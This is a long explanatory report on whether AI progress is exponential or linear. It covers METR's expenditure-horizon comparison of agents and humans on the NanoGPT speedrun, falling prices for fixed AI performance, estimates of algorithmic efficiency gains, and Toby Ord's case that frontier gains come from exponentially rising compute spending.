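Agents can be useful and still cost more than the people they replace. METR (2026) proposed comparing agents with humans using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget, the agent would achieve more than the human, and with a larger one it would achieve less. METR expects this pattern because agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then struggle to find more.

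METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy in predicting text as fast as possible. Everyone uses the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. The training runs are far smaller than those for frontier models, but some of the contest's ideas carry over. Its best-known product is Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 later adopted.

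People did most of this work. In an earlier analysis of the first 77 records, METR (2026) found four that credited an AI agent alongside a human. None introduced a deep new idea, although one agent found out that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. METR cautions that the four records look much like other recent human contributions and that nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded them.

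To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to achieve improvements that added up to 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled up the estimates because they were too low for the six known records. METR settled on 16 hours per percentage point, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

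Six models then started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's rate, people would have achieved Opus 4.8's gain for about $3,750.

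The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas and rejected some of the rest because they fitted the contest's exact target too closely. The maintainer described most of the ideas as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, largely by changing the same few settings. The best idea was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which the model found by studying its timing logs.

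METR's conclusion depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The table gives the expenditure horizons of the two strongest models under three assumptions.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' costs also include computing, while the human figure covers only labour. Experiments on rented chips made up 70–90% of the agents' spending in most runs. METR left out the contributors' computing costs because the two it interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, but doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the largest speed-up they reached.

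Agents look much cheaper on tasks with a definite end. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. This is compatible with the speedrun finding, because the speedrun has no definite end and an agent must always find another improvement after people have already found dozens.

METR tested only agents working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that this leaves out the usual arrangement, in which a person decides where to use the agent. METR expects people who use agents well to outperform both people and agents working alone, but it has not measured by how much.

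Newer models have also done better on a related contest limited to the method for adjusting the weights. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting point and the best human result, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, Opus 5 54% and Anthropic's Fable 5 82%. Part of Fable 5's lead came from running for almost nine days, compared with about three for each Opus model. The published results imply that after 24 hours Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap, Opus 5 about 36% and Opus 4.8 about 16%. These figures do not give an expenditure horizon, and newer models may have seen more of the human solutions in training. Still, METR's results for models from the first half of 2026 are a poor guide to what their successors can do.

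### Complexity and friction inside a laboratory

In his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will reduce the gains from each round of improvement. He says one source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single measure, while a good researcher has to make many ideas work together in one model. He also says more than 90% of the difficulty in the final training stages comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

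Lambert gave an earlier example in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, his 2025 reply to *AI 2027*. While training the model Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert considers this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising one score. In both of his essays, he also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more people learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to advance.

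Lambert expects diminishing returns from adding agents, too. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and someone has to give them useful work. A researcher can direct three or four agents profitably, and some can manage 30 or 40, but he doubts that many people could think of 300 tasks a day. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of the work can be split among n workers, then

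speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If agents can divide 80% of the work on a project among themselves, ten agents can finish it about 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than five times as fast.

A fivefold speed-up would still transform a laboratory, and the limit rises as models learn to do more of the work, reaching tenfold when they do 90% of it. People may not always have to supply the tasks either, since Chen and colleagues' agents did as well without human ideas, at least on problems that can be scored automatically.

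Lambert also mentions internal politics. Leaders have to divide scarce computing power between research and paying customers, and he doubts they would let agents run unsupervised experiments with billions of dollars' worth of it. He considers this a minor constraint.

These are an experienced practitioner's judgements, and Lambert does not measure how much each friction slows progress. He expects the record to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, but friction alone does not imply linear growth. If friction halved the gain from each cycle of a feedback loop, growth could still be exponential, only slower. For growth to become linear, improvements would have to get harder fast enough to cancel out the extra research that better AI makes possible.

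In 2025 Lambert predicted much progress but no "obvious acceleration". In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which counts against that forecast but does not by itself show that AI caused the change. In a 2026 essay, Lambert had already expected a year or more of rapid progress as laboratories used AI to collect the easy gains. He predicted that agents would take over basic model research as well as engineering, but doubted that they would discover the next fundamental change in how AI works.

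## The case that AI output per dollar has grown exponentially

The prices of AI services since GPT-3.5 fit an exponential trend much better than a linear one, although Lambert expects AI progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The claim is that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a roughly constant factor each year, so the amount of that work a dollar buys has grown by the same factor. Estimates of that factor range from about 5 to several hundred, depending on the task, the period and the method. This claim does not cover the price of using the best model available at each date, which has risen.

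### How much the price of GPT-3.5's performance fell

The best-known figure comes from the *AI Index 2025*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Matching GPT-3.5 means correctly answering 64.8% of the questions on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 16,000 questions. The figures agree with price data from Epoch AI, which also include prices between those two dates.

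| Date | Cheapest model with GPT-3.5's score or better | Price per million tokens | Tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 | 50,000 |
| 6 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | 500,000 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | $0.75 | 1.3 million |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 2 million |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 7.7 million |
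| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | 10 million |
| 3 October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | 14.3 million |

Dividing $20 by $0.07 gives a fall of about 286-fold. Stanford HAI says this took approximately 18 months, which would mean 43-fold a year, but November 2022 to October 2024 is 23 months. Over 23 months the fall works out at

286^(12/23) ≈ 19-fold a year,

or a halving every 2.8 months. Epoch AI's exact dates are only 22 months apart, which raises the rate to about 22-fold.

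The price halfway through the period helps distinguish linear from exponential growth. If tokens per dollar had grown linearly from the first row of the table to the last, the price on 6 November 2023, almost exactly the midpoint, would have been about $0.14. If they had grown exponentially, it would have been about $1.14. The actual price fell that day from $2 to $0.75.

The rate of decline varied a lot, though. OpenAI cut the price 10-fold in three months when it released GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from then until October 2024 the price fell only about 8-fold a year. Epoch AI's data run to February 2025 and include no cheaper model at this level after October 2024.

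### Why Epoch AI's rates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and conversation. Each time a model set a new record on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, Epoch AI kept the models that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices. Providers charge different rates for the tokens a model reads and writes, so each price is an average that weights reading three times as heavily as writing. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because their long outputs make the price per token misleading.

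Epoch AI used logarithms because an exponential curve fitted the prices much better than a straight line did. This is a weak test of whether output per dollar grew linearly. Linear growth would make the price fall steeply at first and then level off, whereas a straight-line price falls by equal amounts until it drops below zero. The midpoint of GPT-3.5's price path tests for linear growth more directly.

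The median price fall across all benchmarks and thresholds was 50-fold a year. The slowest falls, at around 9-fold a year, were for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on general knowledge and coding, measured over about a year and a half. The fastest, at about 900-fold a year, was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. That rate is based on four models released within seven months, during which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. The 900-fold figure is an extrapolation of that pace to a full year.

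When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that prices are falling faster than before, but is less sure that the fastest declines will last. Rates measured over shorter periods are also less reliable.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on how the trend line is fitted. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark. An ordinary regression, which treats the scatter as errors in cost, gave a halving time of 2.4 months, or about a 31-fold fall in cost per year. With the same data, treating the scatter as errors in time gave a halving time of about one month, or a fall of more than 3,000-fold per year.

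Some thresholds are also easy to pass. In Epoch AI's lead example, the price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 answered 33% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options yields 25%. Even so, the cheapest model to pass the threshold, Microsoft's Phi 4, scored 53%.

Prices fall much more slowly when they aren't adjusted for quality. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly 3-fold a year. Prices took 1.1 years to halve within the cheapest class of models and about 1.6 years within the middle class. Buyers therefore gain most by switching to a newer, smaller model that performs as well as their old one.

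### Why *The Price of Progress* finds a slower fall

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include reasoning models. The largest set, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

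They fitted one equation per benchmark to the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · log(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ · t.

The middle term accounts for the higher price of better scores, so β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a given score. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics problems modelled on the American exam AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points the true figure could be anywhere from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise.

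Gundlach and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between their result and Epoch AI's. They count all the tokens used, they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data miss the first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The third explanation is doubtful, since Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024. Token counts probably matter more. Epoch AI compared six of its trends with the cost of full benchmark runs and found similar declines. In the trend with the largest difference, the full cost fell 200-fold a year while the price per token fell 400-fold. But Epoch AI had already excluded reasoning models, which use the most tokens.

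A single equation also averages over easy and hard levels of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond results into bands, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The first model to reach a high score is often extremely expensive, which leaves a lot of room for savings. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, in late 2024. At low scores, developers have probably made most of the easy savings already.

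To find out how much of the fall in price came from better methods, Gundlach and colleagues separately examined open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They attributed the difference between the price fall for these models and the fall for all models to shrinking profit margins. They then divided out a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs and attributed the rest to better methods, so that the three factors multiply to give the total.

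| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better methods | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total price fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Better methods made the largest contribution on both benchmarks, but the 3.2 is a remainder with a wide margin of error, from 1.5 to 6.8. It also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, rather than only the best value at each date, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed. The estimate for competition could be too high if companies with closed models improved their methods faster than open developers did.

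### What makes the same performance cheaper

Smaller models cost less to run because a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with a tenth of the weights therefore needs about a tenth of the arithmetic. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed 60% with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction by Stanford HAI's count.

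Small models perform this well partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. a16z, a venture capital firm with investments in AI, wrote in November 2024 that small models also perform well because developers train them on far more text than is optimal for a given training budget. The extra training adds a one-time cost, but the smaller model is cheaper to run each time someone uses it.

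Sparse models do less arithmetic per token than dense models of the same size, which use all their weights for every token. The usual sparse design, called mixture of experts, divides much of the network into blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models in November 2025, these designs were the best value at medium and high scores on GPQA Diamond. Dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores but stopped improving at around 60% correct. The sparse models were often newer and improved in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

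Providers can also store each weight with less numerical precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, a technique known as quantization. The chip then has half as much data to fetch from memory, and this fetching often limits its speed. Models tend to lose some accuracy when quantization is taken too far, and a16z was unsure how much further it could go.

Better serving software gets more work out of the same chips. A server can process requests from many users together, so it fetches the model's weights once for the whole batch. It can also save its work on text it has already processed, such as a long document that a user asks several questions about. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, reused tokens cost about a tenth as much as new ones.

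Recent reasoning models may also need fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about an Epoch AI analysis, compares two OpenAI models on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens at a high reasoning setting to solve about 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at a low setting with 5 million tokens. Token use fell almost ninefold in eight months, but the cost saving also depends on each model's price per token.

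Chips contribute less. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly fall in cost at 30%, which is about a 1.4-fold gain per dollar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the gain at about 1.3-fold. At the 1.3-fold rate, hardware alone would take more than two years to halve the price.

All of these changes lower the provider's cost, but the price can also fall because the provider accepts less profit. *Prices Tumble* describes a price war in 2024. After DeepSeek cut its price to $0.14 per million input tokens, Alibaba and ByteDance went lower still, and Baidu made two of its models free even though it still had to pay for the chips and electricity.

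Shrinking profit margins cannot produce an exponential trend for long. A provider that keeps 80% of its price as profit can cut the price fivefold by giving up that profit, but any further cut means selling at a loss. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that margins explained the price falls it measured. However, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that prices of openly licensed models fell more slowly and evenly than prices overall, which suggests that competition accounts for some of the sudden drops.

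### How fast training methods improve

More efficient training also raises output per dollar, because it makes a model of a given quality cheaper to build and often smaller. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) concluded that the cost of training models for prominent tasks was falling exponentially, and faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It also noted that gains from hardware and methods multiply. If chips improve 1.4-fold in a year and methods improve 3-fold, the cost falls 4.2-fold.

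The usual starting point for language models is a 2024 paper in which Anson Ho and others estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covered only pretraining and assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI's essay, whose author worked on the paper, the economist Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could push the estimate up or down, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The bias depends on whether the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods.

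Ho and colleagues tried a different approach in 2025, using the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k · log F + b,

where b represents the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, built with the same methods. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

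e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a 4-fold fall, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold (no progress) and 50-fold. The formula also assumes that better methods help small and large models equally.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers models from 2023 to 2025. Scher tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of several levels on a composite of ten benchmarks. That compute fell about 60-fold a year by a weighted average of the trends, and 16-fold by the median. The trends for single levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold.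 Scher expects the true rate to be about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone else has already reached. Developers who are catching up know that the capability is possible and can often train on the leading model's output. Developers at the frontier don't have these advantages, so progress there may well be slower, and it is more relevant to whether AI research is speeding up.

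As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher on tests than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which is roughly consistent with a 60-fold yearly gain in training efficiency. Despite this gain, the newer model cost more to use, because it generated far more tokens at about the same price per token.

In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the capability scores, objected that the method was unreliable and that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When Scher removed both, the average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. Shah withdrew the point about the two models and agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up, but still thought the method overstated progress. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in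 the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and Shah predicted a fall of about 13-fold.

Much of the measured progress may come from a few old ideas. Epoch AI's essay describes another paper by Hans Gundlach and others, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the network design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.2-fold per year. Most of that gain came from the Transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

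If this is right, efficiency rose partly because companies kept building larger models, which benefit more from the same ideas. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure relies on extending the trend to 100,000 times as many operations. They also did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI's essay describes as a major source of progress.

The estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold therefore measure different things. The 3-fold figure covers pretraining up to 2023. The 60-fold figure includes distillation, later stages of training and the extra reasoning that recent models do when they answer. It also starts from the first model to reach each level, which may have used more compute than it needed. Few companies publish their training compute, so every estimate rests on a small number of models. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is 10-fold a year, with an 80%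 chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

Several writers point out that the 3-fold gain in training matches the 3-fold gain from better methods in *The Price of Progress*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both alongside Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold. But the gain in running models should be smaller than the gain in training them. Developers have usually increased model size and the amount of training text together, so training compute grows with the square of model size, while compute per token grows only in proportion to it. A 10-fold reduction in training compute would then make the model about 3.2 times cheaper to run. Epoch AI's guess of 10-fold for training thus fits the 3.2-fold fall in running costs better than the older 3-fold estimate does. The rule is only approximate, because developers now often train small models for longer.

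### Whether tuning to benchmarks explains the fall

Prices at a fixed score can fall without real improvement if cheap models do well on the test but badly on other tasks. Developers may accidentally train on the test questions or choose training data that resemble them. Epoch AI thinks developers have used benchmarks to guide training more often since 2024, which is also when the fastest price declines in its data began. Some of the recent acceleration in price declines could therefore come from tuning models to the tests.

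One of Epoch AI's six benchmarks, Chatbot Arena, is harder to game in this way because it has no list of correct answers to learn. People put their own questions to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from $2 to $0.07 per million tokens over the same 19 months on both Chatbot Arena and MMLU. The price of matching GPT-4 fell from $37.50 to $0.07 in 19 months on Chatbot Arena, but had fallen only to $0.18 after 23 months on MMLU. If leaked test answers were the main cause of these declines, the price should have fallen faster on MMLU. Chatbot Arena is still an imperfect check, because developers can tune a model to write in a style that people like.

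Tuning would also have to become steadily more effective to create an exponential trend on its own. If it inflated scores by the same amount every year, it would change the price at each date but not the rate of decline. If tuning did become more effective, and a measured price fall of 10-fold a year was really 5-fold, the price would have fallen 125-fold after three years instead of 1,000-fold, and output per dollar would still have grown exponentially.

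## The case that gains are linear and bought with rising spending

The best AI performance available costs more than it did a year ago, even though last year's performance now costs a fraction of what it did then. People who describe AI progress as linear usually point to this rising price at the frontier. They argue that each equal improvement there takes several times as much compute as the one before, so each extra dollar buys less new capability, and that progress has looked steady because companies have increased their spending exponentially. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes this case most fully in a series of essays from 2025 and a public discussion of them in early 2026.

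### Why equal gains need multiplied compute

Suppose a model's score on a test depends on the compute C behind it as

score = 20 + 15 · log₁₀(C),

where C is 1 at the start. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 15 points.

| Compute | Score | Points gained per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – |
| 10 | 35% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.0017 |

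A company that multiplies its compute by ten every year gains 15 points every year. A company that adds nine units every year also reaches 35% after the first year, but only 39% after the second and 42% after the third.

These scores form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warns that AI companies often use such charts and that readers mistake the line for healthy returns. Here the line means that costs grow exponentially while the score rises by equal steps.

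Kaplan, McCandlish and others at OpenAI measured diminishing returns of this kind in pretraining in 2020. They tracked the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and found that it fell as a very small power of compute:

loss = k · C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Ord points out that GPT-3 used roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was clearly better than the last, but Ord argues that in any other field people would expect that from 70 times the resources.

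Better methods reduce the compute needed for every score, but in Ord's view they leave the shape of the curve unchanged. In the worked example, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, the same as tripling compute. If efficiency tripled every year, a company with a fixed budget would gain about 7 points a year, and the price of any given score would fall by two-thirds each year. The same progress can therefore produce linear gains in score and exponentially falling prices.

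Ord also accepts that loss is a poor guide to a model's usefulness. A small reduction in loss might let a model do work worth far more than the extra compute costs, which is why companies have been willing to pay for that compute.

### Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

According to Ord, companies stopped getting much from larger pretraining runs in 2024 and began to use compute to give models more reinforcement learning and to let them reason longer before answering. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, it published a chart for each of these two uses, showing scores on AIME mathematics problems.

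In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared the slopes of the two lines. Increasing the reasoning compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute, as in the worked example. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate: the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

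In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of an Anthropic model's improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much came from writing more tokens. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasons before answering, with an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. For each benchmark, he drew a line relating the reasoning model's score to the number of tokens it wrote. He credited reinforcement learning with the gap between the older model's score and the line at the same number of tokens. He attributed the rest of the improvement to writing more tokens, in one case up to 30 times as many.

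| Benchmark | Points from reinforcement learning | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The distinction matters because a company pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. But the result covers only one pair of models from one company, and Ord could not test whether later rounds of reinforcement learning had the same effect.

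Increasing reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training at first because companies started with so little of it. Ord gives the example of a model whose reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, where ten times as much would still add only 10%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimates that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would now take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which he considers infeasible.

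### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, and that early users may pay a lot for a new capability. It mainly objects that the high price does not last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If rebuilding a complex piece of economic software cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the price could be $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

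Epoch AI's own example shows a slower decline. GPT-5.2 used almost nine times fewer tokens than o4-mini on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also acknowledges that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured decline may be overstated.

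Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. The slope can also change with the training method. In one set of experiments, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, though the experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of training costs.

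These objections weaken Ord's estimate of how expensive reinforcement learning is, and they show that buyers who can wait will pay much less. But new capabilities may still be expensive when they first appear.

### What agents cost per hour of human work

The time horizons of AI agents have grown exponentially, and Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of running them has grown even faster. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If the task would take a person two hours and the agent costs $20 to run on it, the hourly cost is $10.

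Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. At their most economical points, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more per hour when pushed to their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

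The chart covered few models, and METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models. Ord initially called his evidence moderate, but in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) he described it as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

Redwood Research reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of an agent relative to a person, measured at each model's 50% horizon, had not risen across successive frontier models. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not cost more relative to a person either. When it capped AI spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months. Capping spending is a more direct test than reading costs off a chart, and the result suggests that rising spending explains little of the growth in time horizons.

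Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives a reason why the bills rise anyway. An agent that can complete a day-long project will use more tokens than one that can only fix a small bug, just as a person would charge more for the project. In that case, the bill is higher because the agent did more work, not because each dollar bought less.

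### How runs become more expensive while tokens become cheaper

That explanation does not work for benchmarks with a fixed set of questions, because the amount of work stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose about 3- to 18-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified.

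If the price per token falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as many tokens, running the model costs ten times as much. Reasoning models write far more tokens than earlier models, and the best models are often larger, so each token costs more. Users can also pay for many attempts and keep the best one. Ord cites *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and others in which models made up to thousands of attempts per problem. Between about 20% and 80%, the share of problems solved rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts grew by the same factor.

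Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen if the cost of a run had stayed the same. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.7-fold a year overall, but only about twofold a year at constant cost. They conclude that higher spending accounts for roughly half of the measured progress on that test. Higher spending explained much less of the progress in mathematics and coding. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to run scored about the same as a $1 model from three months earlier.

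The 3- to 18-fold range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for cost among the seven GPQA Diamond record-holders alone, the rate of progress did not change, so the "roughly half" figure comes entirely from the larger group of best-value models. But the rising cost of setting records is hard to dispute, since a single run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars with some models.

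### Whether a completed task has become cheaper

Most buyers use neither the record-holder nor the cheapest model that reaches some threshold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, therefore built an index of the whole market for text and code, using 21,024 list prices and a capability score estimated from many benchmarks. Statistical agencies often track the price of the same product from month to month, and by that method AI prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. This is because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price.

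To count that improvement as a price cut, Zhu fitted the equation

log(price) = α + β · capability + δ,

where δ takes a different value each month. The change in δ is the change in price at constant capability. By this measure, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price actually rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models. It also came in steps, with half of it in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

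A 40% fall means a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much after a year, far less than the 5- to 10-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues found. Zhu gives every listing equal weight, including poor-value models that few people may use. In a subset of 56 models with usage data from 2025, the price fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and 22-fold when Zhu weighted them by use. The result also depends on the capability score. Removing six benchmarks that developers may have trained on barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the central estimate of the annual price fall to between 29% and 32%, depending on how Zhu handled errors in the scores.

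Zhu then tried to measure the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of this index produced conflicting results.

| Version | Period | Change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
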